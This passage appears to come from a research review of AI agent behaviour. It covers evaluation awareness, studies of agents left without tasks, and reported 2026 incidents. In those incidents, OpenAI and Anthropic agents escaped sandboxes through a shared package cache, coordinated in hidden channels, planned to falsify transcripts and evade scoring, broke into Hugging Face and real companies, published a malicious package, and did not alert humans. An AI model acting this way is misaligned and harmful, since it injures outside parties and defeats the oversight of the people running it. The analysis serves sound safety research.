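| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs of awareness linked to a choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Any consideration that it might be in an evaluation | 96% |

The tasks and measures differ too much for these figures to form a trend. Counts based on what models write may also be too low, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to grow, since more capable models should be better at hiding what they have noticed.

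A high rate of suspicion doesn't by itself invalidate a test. cheema separates evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which is the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic's published principles for Claude permit the model to suspect a test but ask it to behave consistently anyway. A little algebra shows how the two combine. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the agent suspects a test, *r*₁ the rate of some behaviour when it does, and *r*₀ the rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is *s r*₁ + (1 − *s*)*r*₀. If the agent is suspicious in a share *s*_T of test runs and *s*_D of runs in ordinary use, then

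test rate − ordinary rate = (*s*_T − *s*_D)(*r*₁ − *r*₀).

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects it is being tested and 10% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of test runs and 10% of ordinary runs, researchers will measure a rate of 2.3%, while the true rate in ordinary use is 9.2%. The error disappears if suspicion doesn't change the agent's behaviour, or if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings. Souly and colleagues therefore argue that awareness triggered by the task does no harm when the same tasks occur in real use, since the agent would be equally suspicious there.

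Anthropic has put considerable effort into measuring suspicion, but cheema complains that the company's report on Mythos 5.2 contains little or no estimate of how suspicion changes the model's behaviour. To get that estimate, researchers have to vary the level of suspicion while keeping the task the same, as peralice did. Comparing transcripts in which the model is suspicious with those in which it isn't is not enough, because the tasks that arouse suspicion differ from those that don't.

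Telling an agent that it is being observed is a poor test of observer effects when the agent already suspects a test. If it suspects one in 96% of runs, the notice can raise that share by at most four percentage points. Even if suspicion cut the agent's misbehaviour by 30 percentage points, the notice would lower the measured rate by at most 1.2 points. A study could therefore find almost no observer effect in an agent that is very sensitive to observation, because the agent already behaved as if watched in most runs without the notice.

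Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. If an agent attacks someone while it thinks it may be in a test, the suspicion hasn't restrained it, and its reasons for suspecting a test may be wrong. Good behaviour under suspicion is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may have caused it. In October 2026, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5 in simulated versions of the July test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation.

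### What covert recording can fix

A recorder on the host leaves no program or log file in the sandbox for the agent to find, and the prompt doesn't need to mention it. According to the Chinese report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when the company told them that a monitor was watching. Researchers who announce their monitoring may therefore have less reasoning to study.

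Covert recording also makes the three-condition experiment possible, since researchers can't measure what agents do after a promise of privacy unless they record those runs too. This makes the promise false, which raises the question of whether researchers may deceive agents. Researchers can avoid the false promise by varying what is in the sandbox rather than what they tell the agent. They could put a visible logging program in a random half of the sandboxes and record every run from the host. Comparing the two halves would show how agents react to an observer they discover for themselves.

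An agent may still have grounds to suspect it is being watched when the recorder is hidden. In AISI's account of the OpenClaw experiment, the clues were certificates, settings, a username and a list of models, all of which would have remained if the recorder had been hidden. The models in the sabotage study became suspicious because of the task. A model may also have learned in training that companies routinely keep transcripts of what agents do, which would give it reason to assume that someone will read its transcript, whatever it finds in the sandbox.

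The surest way to avoid raising an agent's suspicion is to observe it doing real work. The records of AISI staff using Claude Code came from actual projects, so an agent that examined its surroundings closely would have found nothing staged. Researchers can learn from such records how agents handle everyday jobs, but those jobs seldom give an agent an opportunity to sabotage research or steal a password. To see what an agent would do with such an opportunity, researchers have to wait for one to arise or create it.

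## What do agents do when nobody gives them a task?

An agent may finish early, get a vague instruction or lose track of its task after an error, and then it has to choose what to do next. Researchers study these choices by giving an agent tools and time but no assignment. This is hard to arrange because even an agent with no task needs a prompt, and the prompt can suggest what to do.

### Eighteen runs with a memory and a message line

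Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, built a harness that keeps an agent going indefinitely. An ordinary harness stops when the agent finishes its job. This one starts the agent again:

1. The harness sends a system prompt stating that the agent has no external task, together with the agent's earlier messages and reasoning.
2. The agent can use two kinds of tool. One stores, finds and deletes entries in a memory that lasts for the whole run. The other sends a message to a human operator, whose answer comes back as the tool's result.
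3. The agent ends the cycle with a note to itself, containing reflections and a plan.
4. The harness starts the next cycle with that note as input.

The operator could answer messages but not begin a conversation. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since superseded all six, so the results describe the agents of 2025. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

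| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a project | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experimenting on its own behaviour | 4 | Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

One o3 agent worked on algorithms that find short routes by imitating ants' scent trails. It proposed adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics and wrote a simulation in Python. It couldn't run the code, so it traced the program's steps in its reasoning and listed four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its own notes first instead, and in response planned a new experiment with a vaguer prediction. An Opus agent moved from the Ship of Theseus paradox to theories of consciousness and then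 to the fact that its conversation with the operator would end.

Szeider does not claim that such text shows consciousness. All six models also rated every run on a ten-point scale from no experience to human-level experience, and their scores for one Gemini run ranged from 1 to 9.

The study also reports that in 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or its interrupted existence, or tried to keep running after its session ended.

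### What "never" means after 18 runs

The formula for the chance of seeing a rare behaviour at least once also shows how common a behaviour could be if it never appeared. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which *n* independent runs would have only a 5% chance of showing nothing:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 18 runs, the bound is about 15%. An agent that tried to prolong its session in one run out of seven, on average, would still have had a 6% chance of not trying in any of the 18.

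The 15% bound is too low because it treats the 18 runs as alike, and the study's main finding is that the models differ. With only three runs per model, the upper bound for any one model is about 63%. If Grok 4 asked for more capabilities in half of its runs and the other five models never did, the study would still have had a one in eight chance of recording no requests. Researchers would need 299 runs of a model without an event to get its bound below 1%. They can't count each cycle as a separate run, because each cycle starts from the note the previous one left.

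GPT-5 chose a project in all three of its runs, which Szeider calls deterministic behaviour. By the same arithmetic, that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. Szeider also ran the models at a temperature of 0.2 or less, which reduces randomness and so tends to make runs resemble each other. Runs can still differ at low temperatures, since Grok 4 ran at zero and produced all three patterns.

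The differences between developers are harder to attribute to chance. All six runs of OpenAI's models were projects, while none of the nine runs of Anthropic's and Google's models were. If those 15 results were assigned to the runs at random, this split would have a 1 in 5,005 chance of occurring. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the developers were grouped after seeing the results. Still, the 18 runs show that these models behaved differently in this set-up, though they are far too few to rule out any behaviour for any of the models.

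### What the prompt and the operator contributed

Szeider's system prompt describes the agent as "task-free" but also as "designed for continuous exploration", and says it "must proactively choose what to explore". This is a kind of assignment, and it discourages the agent from doing nothing. The prompt also tells the agent that it exists in cycles, that its memories persist, and that it writes private notes to its next cycle. The agents had no files, websites or programs to investigate, so their own situation was among the few concrete subjects available. It isn't surprising that 11 of the 18 runs were about the agent itself.

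The operator's answers probably steered some runs further. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then picked emergence as its first topic, and the operator approved its definition and supplied examples. When the Opus agent connected its own nature to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the operator questioned the link, and the agent turned to scientific theories instead. The same agent's closing thoughts on finitude came after the operator mentioned being mortal.

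The models that wrote to the operator most were also the introspective ones. Sonnet 4 averaged 8.3 messages per run, Opus 4.1 averaged 7.7, and Gemini averaged 5.3, and all nine of their runs fell into the two introspective patterns. GPT-5 averaged 2.3 messages, Grok 4 averaged 2.0, and o3 averaged 0.7. The conversations may have encouraged introspection, or introspective agents may have had more to ask. Szeider could have distinguished between these explanations by running the same models with an operator who gave only fixed, neutral replies.

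The agents also knew that an operator hosted the system, which matters if agents act differently when they see signs of observation. More importantly, they had no tools for acting on anything outside the system. They could not browse, run code or open a file, so no agent could have copied itself or entered another system. The lack of escape attempts is therefore almost no evidence about agents that have a command line. The lack of requests for more capabilities is stronger evidence, because every agent could have asked the operator for anything. The averages imply that the agents sent about 79 messages in the whole study, and they never used one to ask for more capabilities. But o3 sent only about two messages, which gave it little opportunity to ask.

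### Files to read and nothing to do

No one appears to have repeated Szeider's design with current models. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) is the closest later study. It is much larger, but its ten models are mostly small or older. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model used in both studies.

Kozachek and Srivastava built four folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's participatory budget and a hospital's staffing plan. Each folder contained problems that an attentive reader could find and work on, including overdue reviews and gaps in the data. Nothing in a folder changed unless the agent changed it. The agent could read and write files, run restricted Python code or declare itself finished, and it had up to 50 turns. Three prompts gave it no task: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task."

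In 80.3% of these 1,800 runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it hit the limit. Agents were rarely inactive. They read the records in 96.9% of runs, but then mostly kept reading. Only 18.7% of runs produced a document or a task of the agent's own choosing, compared with 16.0% in an almost empty sandbox, a difference small enough to be chance. When a fourth prompt asked for a short summary of the files, 86.0% of runs produced something, although in half of those runs the agent never opened the records.

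These agents were also much less philosophical than Szeider's. Reflection of any kind took up 6.2% of turns across the whole study. Sonnet 4 typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped, whereas in Szeider's harness it spent three runs of ten cycles studying itself. Since the model was the same, the set-up probably explains much of the difference. Kozachek and Srivastava let the agent stop, while Szeider's harness restarted it each time it finished.

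Some of the agents were idle because they had no way to ask for instructions. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. We therefore can't tell from the idle runs how often the agents had no idea what to do and how often they were waiting for permission.

Training may also discourage undirected activity. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents no task in three environments and measured the share of important places, objects and states they discovered within 100 steps. The small open-weight model Qwen3-4B found 28.5% on average. After further training that rewarded it for completing tasks, it found 18.8%.

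### Do agents contact each other unasked?

Agents can also have a clear task but no instructions about one aspect of their behaviour. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents communicate when each could do the job alone. The study followed the July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI set up their own message channel before the attack on Hugging Face. It covers 13 models, including several of the most capable of 2026.

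Each run had five copies of one model in separate workspaces. Each copy had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, could test only a limited number of inputs on each function, and was scored only on its own predictions. In the main comparison, all five copies had the same eight functions and eight tests per function, so they could learn a lot by pooling their results, but nobody told them that they shared anything.

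The researchers varied what the agents could find out about a channel:

| Condition | How an agent could learn of a channel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | There was none | No communication possible |
| Message board | One sentence in the prompt named the board and its two tools | Between 0 and about 35 messages per run, depending on the model |
| Shared folder with a note | The prompt didn't mention it; a file asked for data | Some models replied often, one never |
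| Empty shared folder | The prompt didn't mention it | No communication |

With a board, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run, compared with 29 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 28 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 posted about five, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and three other Claude models posted none. Models that scored higher when working alone tended to post more, but Argon scored only slightly higher alone than Fable 5.1 and posted about six times as much.

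Only three models gained much from the exchange. Argon's average score rose from 0.629 to 0.943 out of 1, and Sol and Astra gained about 0.11 and 0.10. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to hold their remaining tests until it had done some screening, and they then divided the work. Fable agents usually solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end, when it was seldom useful to anyone.

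The folder experiment comes closer to unprompted contact. The researchers removed the board and placed a file called status.txt in a folder that all five agents could write to. The file contained a message from an invented "Agent 006", asking whoever read it to share task numbers, observations and discoveries. The system prompt didn't mention the folder or any other agent, but it told each agent to explore its entire workspace and read the text files there, so finding the note was part of following instructions.

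The main comparison had 120 runs, 30 for each of four models. Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run where they had four or eight tests per function, and wrote less when they had 32 and could manage alone. Terra, another OpenAI model, wrote fewer messages, and Fable 5.1 rarely wrote any. In their reasoning, some Fable agents dismissed the note as irrelevant or possibly untrustworthy. In 30 further runs, 149 of the 150 Luna agents came across the note, and none answered it.

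In the control, where the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. This suggests that Sol and Astra were responding to an invitation, but Eichhorn and colleagues mention the result in one sentence of their main text, without the number of runs, so it isn't clear how rare such attempts could be. The agents at OpenAI built a channel out of a shared package cache without any invitation from the researchers, which this experiment did not reproduce. The study is good evidence that some current models will use an opening to talk to strangers when it helps their score. It doesn't show how often they would create the opening themselves, and agents with a score to improve may also behave differently from agents with nothing to do.

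### Longer runs with less control

All these experiments are short. Some hobbyists have left agents running for weeks, with real accounts and changing instructions, and have seen behaviour that could hardly appear in a 50-turn run.

In February 2026, one owner ran three agents on an otherwise empty server for about two weeks. All three used Claude Opus 4.6 and could install software, browse the web and send each other messages. Each had its own account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and they shared an account on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The record consists of the owner's observations and excerpts from sessions, with no counts.

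These agents had plenty of guidance. The owner set them several tasks, including attracting attention on Moltbook and betting on Manifold, and told them countless times to carry on or do as they liked. An automatic reminder also woke them regularly and suggested things to check. The owner still regards their behaviour as effectively autonomous, partly because the owner's messages made up only about a ten-millionth of the text the agents read. But even a few words can evidently have a large effect, since the same account describes agents that reliably picked one of the owner's examples when told they could do anything.

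Without a concrete request, the agents made up a small project, such as a simulation, then lost momentum and stopped. Over longer periods, they became more willing to do questionable things. When the owner proposed a stunt in which an agent would pose as Moltbook's elected government, a fresh instance of the model objected that this was dishonest, while a long-running one agreed enthusiastically. Two agents built a program to upvote each other's posts, and a third, which arrived later, asked to be left out.

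The second account, *The Container That Forgot to Stop*, follows a single agent for longer. It describes the later activity of the Kimi K2.5 agent whose observer had spent 15 cycles reading empty directories. Over a 37-day experiment, a timer woke the agent 842 times, at first every 30 minutes and later every ten. By the end, the container held 689 files, including essays, activity logs and an operating manual the agent wrote for itself.

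According to *The Observation System*, this agent did have a task, which was to build up capabilities and form relationships on social platforms for AI agents. In the first two weeks, the operator spent about two hours repairing the set-up and sent the agent prompts through a chat service. At least one prompt was meant to get it working again after it had begun answering every wake-up with "heartbeat ok". For the last 23 days, the operator only glanced at automatic summaries.

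The agent graded its own progress and counted any action as progress. At one point it replied to the same three discussions for 25 wake-ups in a row, using identical templates, and scored each as progress. It then recognised the loop, stopped and wrote an accurate analysis of the problem. According to the account, it did not apply the lesson to all its later posts, and the list of its discussions includes one title four times. The last status file, written shortly before the model subscription ran out, recorded continuous progress.

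The agent in *The Container That Forgot to Stop* was posting on public sites, and Moltbook had suspended it after it left 21 comments in 22 minutes. The paper's conclusion that nothing the agent did had consequences outside the container is therefore too generous.

A better-documented project, the AI Village, gives a group of agents their own computers and a group chat, and lets them choose their own goals every few weeks. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that these have ranged from philosophical conversations with humans to a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day. AI Digest, which runs the project, limits the choice through its instructions. In December 2025, it asked the agents to replace their previous goal with something entirely new (AI Digest, 2025). The opening message in AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) urged them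 "not to sleep, wait, or monitor", which discourages the most common behaviour in Kozachek and Srivastava's runs.

During that week in February, one agent wrote 52 essays in a day, mostly about how agents work together, and several built a timeline of the Village's history. Some reported uploading work that had never reached the server. A language model wrote the summary of that week, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

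These accounts can't show how often agents behave in a given way, because each follows one group or one agent through a single history. The owners also chose which episodes to describe, stepped in when something interested or worried them, and had no comparison group. The accounts can still suggest experiments. For instance, to find out whether running for a long time weakens an agent's objections, researchers could save an agent's history after an hour, three days and ten days, put the same dubious request to a hundred copies from each point, and compare how many refuse.

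### What recurs and what varies

Agents without a task repeat themselves in almost every study. Agents in Kozachek and Srivastava's study spent 27% of all turns re-reading files, and the Kimi agent recycled its posts. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) offers an explanation from a simpler set-up, in which an agent built on Qwen3-4B invented a task, solved it and saved notes to a file before the next run. Sometimes it forgot to record that it had finished a task, or saved the result without saying what the task was. On the next run it could not tell that it had already done the work, so it proposed the same task again. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, the action and the outcome together.

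Instructions disappear in the same way. When a user asked the Qwen agent for more original tasks, it complied in the next run, but it hadn't saved the request and soon went back to its old habits. The owner of the three Claude agents told them to write their rules down, but they later failed to check the list. An instruction no longer has any effect once it drops out of the history that the harness sends, or out of the summary that replaces that history.

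The same mechanism may account for some of the drift. One of the three Claude agents drew up a plan to exploit flaws in Manifold's software. The harness then compacted the agent's history, replacing the full text with a summary, and the agent refused to carry out its own plan. Only the text in the model's context had changed between the two decisions. This is a single episode, but it suggests that an agent's growing readiness to bend rules can depend on the accumulated conversation and may disappear once that conversation is removed.

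The choice of activity varies much more. Nachkov and colleagues' agent wrote calculators, password generators and several programs for recognising perfect numbers, which are common exercises in training data. Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy under Szeider's prompt. In Kozachek and Srivastava's folders, the share of open-ended runs that produced anything ranged from zero for Gemma-3-12B to 90% for Apertus-8B, though much of Apertus-8B's output was boilerplate. The models ranked similarly by output with and without the records, so the tendency to produce something seems to depend partly on the model.

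Other tendencies depend heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. Kozachek and Srivastava replaced "Do what you want." with each of two paraphrases. In the almost empty sandbox, rewording the prompts cut one model's attempts to test its limits, such as importing blocked software, from around three turns per run to nearly none. In the folder about a college, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original sentence, in none with one paraphrase and in all of them with the other. There were only ten runs for each paraphrase, but a difference between none and all is far too large to be chance. Two researchers who each used only one of the paraphrases would have reported opposite findings as firm traits of the model.

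## What happened when agents thought to be isolated reached real systems?

Agents without a task mostly re-read the same files, but agents with a task they can't complete may behave very differently, as OpenAI and Anthropic found out in the summer of 2026. Both had run security tests that they believed were cut off from the internet, and in both cases agents got out and broke into real companies' systems. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in the boundary around them, while Anthropic's went through a boundary that a misconfiguration had left open. It is harder to say how much the set-ups were to blame and how much the models were, and Anthropic changed its answer within six weeks.

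### The link between OpenAI's sandboxes

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. Most of the later trouble came from agents running on an unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had also left out the safeguards it applies to its public models, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

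Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the tasks (22%) before the incident. The second figure may be lower partly because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag, which let models solve some impossible tasks by other means. Of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

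OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes use a shared internal package repository, which ran on a program called Artifactory. The repository did have internet access, which it used to download packages, and it kept copies of them. Like other shared caches, it connected runs that should have been independent.

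Agents had discovered both weaknesses two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent working on a spreadsheet task couldn't open the files the task linked to. It tried to make the repository fetch them, but failed and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database and left a note asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had used the repository to reach the internet, and a month later agents had administrator access to the repository itself.

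On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the repository. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. An internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were. The tests resumed on 7 July.

### From a request for help to an attack

On 8 July, an agent got stuck on a task in which the vulnerable part of the program produced output that nothing else used. It concluded that the flaw could never reveal the flag. It had noticed traces of other agents in the repository, so it asked them for ideas by putting a message in a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

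Within an hour, one of the agents suggested that they could cheat by calculating the flags from public information, and another later confirmed it. But some agents had read the paper describing the benchmark, which mentions a second check on whether an agent used the intended vulnerability. They assumed that OpenAI's scorer would check their transcripts and reject a calculated flag, and most of the hacking that followed was an attempt to get around this. OpenAI's scorer had no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

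Hundreds of agents divided up the work. Some tried to replace their target programs with easier versions, some tried to interfere with the scoring, and others worked on falsifying their transcripts. One agent with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Agents near the end of their budgets sometimes agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail, such as crashing their own target to see what would replace it. METR concluded that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

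The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents hoped that the company's servers held earlier runs of the benchmark or clues about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. Early the next day, it uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files. The share of agents on the message board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. In total, about 700 agents took part.

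METR used analysis agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 of the 100 showed an interest in the scorer. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

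Some agents still showed restraint. When an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. METR thinks the agent that objected probably also took part in the attack. A few agents read the messages and refused to join.

Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

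By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private data, put part of it in public datasets, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and messaging platform. They also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

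Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, after most of the runs involved had ended. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July but didn't know which model was responsible, although it later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July. By then, the agents had broken into some of OpenAI's research systems, which set off an alert, and investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere.

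### What METR could check

METR's report is the main independent check on OpenAI's account. METR had access to the transcripts and messages and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It took no payment apart from the computing credit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing OpenAI removed was important to its conclusions.

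METR also acknowledges a less direct pressure. It knew that its report could discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings.

Nearly all the evidence in METR's investigation comes from 7 to 13 July. METR didn't examine the activity in May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, or how the behaviour arose in training. It also couldn't run experiments on the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

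The only account of what went wrong in training comes from OpenAI. OpenAI found that agents probed their environments and contacted each other without permission more often as one training run progressed. This run contributed to the research model, and the training reinforced the probing. OpenAI believes the unauthorised contact began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. A 23-page report by Hugging Face gives the victim's side, though Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI contributed to it.

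### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records, Anthropic found four incidents. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, the security company that created MegaCorp. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope. In each run, a single agent worked for between 10 and 34 hours.

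The oldest incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, gained administrator access with a password it found there, and read one person's personal information. It stopped when it ran out of tokens.

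Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. In four runs, it failed to break into the application and then found a real company with nearly the same name. It broke into that company's systems, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted a user's account. It had taken about 1,800 actions against the intended target in that run before it turned to the real company.

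Claude Mythos 5 learned that employees of its fictional target would install a software package that nobody had yet registered on PyPI, Python's public package repository. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. To get an account, it tried many times to obtain an email address, a phone number and money. After it published the package, 15 real systems installed and ran it within about an hour, before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. The model used credentials leaked from one of these systems to enter that company's live database.

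The fourth model was an unnamed research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down during the exercise because it had been set to run for only 24 hours. The model searched for the machine and reached the internet. It spent some 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and scanned about 9,000 addresses. It then broke into one company's application, believing it was another contestant's target. It stopped when it later recognised that the company was real.

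Anthropic describes weak passwords and systems that required no login, and none of the intrusions involved sophisticated hacking. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations then known to be affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### What the models believed

Anthropic first judged, based on the models' written reasoning, that its incidents were closer to operational failures. The prompts had misinformed the models about the internet, so it seemed arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found there as part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after testing the reasoning with experiments.

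One method was to interrupt Mythos 5 during the run and ask it about real-world harm. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged possible effects on real systems in about 88% of answers. This fell to about 15% within the next couple of hundred actions and to near zero by the time it published. It had found nothing in between to justify its growing confidence that real systems would not be affected. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

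The other main method was resampling, in which researchers re-ran a model from a chosen point in an edited transcript. Evidence that the target was real had barely affected what Mythos 5 did, as described earlier, but other changes had larger effects:

| Model | What the researchers added | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | Never tried to publish by the original route; looked for a simulated one in 22% of re-runs |
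| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's limits just before the next action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Research model | Nothing; re-run from the point where it had recognised a real company | Backed off in 5.5% |
| Research model | A line in its own reasoning stating that the company was real | Backed off in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Accessed it in 67%, compared with 69% without the record |
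| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the target that access was not permitted | Accessed it in 23%, mostly just to read |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never accessed it |

All three models responded far more to a direct statement than to evidence from which they could have inferred the same thing. This is a serious weakness in an agent that has escaped by accident, because researchers who don't know the boundary is open can't tell the agent that it is.

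The scope reminders also quickly became less effective, stopping the model less than half as often after only three turns of its own activity. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the other two incidents it studied in depth. An instruction given at the start of a run with nearly 2,000 actions may have little influence by the end, although the experiment didn't test such long intervals.

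The result for the research model undermines one of the more hopeful findings from July, that Anthropic's newest model had stopped by itself. When the researchers re-ran that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only about one re-run in 18. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if the same disposition governed all these decisions, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

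What the models believed remains uncertain. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found signs that the model represented the environment as real in 19% of the actions where it had called the environment simulated. The tools can produce false explanations, so Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence. Resampling is also limited because each re-run begins with a transcript in which the model has already misbehaved, which may encourage it to continue.

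Even so, the experiments support Anthropic's change of position. It now identifies biased reasoning and recklessness as two alignment problems, where recklessness means being willing to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm. Recklessness can be identified without settling what the models believed. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. When researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of answers, but when they asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had.

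### Running the scenario again

Four incidents can't show how often models behave like this, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one, the agent gets a capture-the-flag exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, on a realistic but simulated internet. Anthropic measured the share of runs in which the agent did at least one severely harmful thing, such as publishing a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system:

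| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Mythos 5 is the exception in this group, so the results fit a return to the earlier level more closely than steady progress.

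The improvement was clearer in a second scenario, in which an agent could complete ordinary programming work only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 made a concrete attempt in 59% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

These rates don't carry over to ordinary use. A language model ran the simulation and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often agents meet such conditions elsewhere. In every run with a severely harmful action, the agent also expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true in these tests. Comparisons between models are more informative because all the models faced the same kind of scenario, but some may be better at recognising a simulation.

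A third scenario recreated parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic took the 80 tasks from real training environments, and each task either had led models to cheat or was open to cheating. This result supports OpenAI's view that rewarded cheating in training contributed to its own incident, but doesn't prove it.

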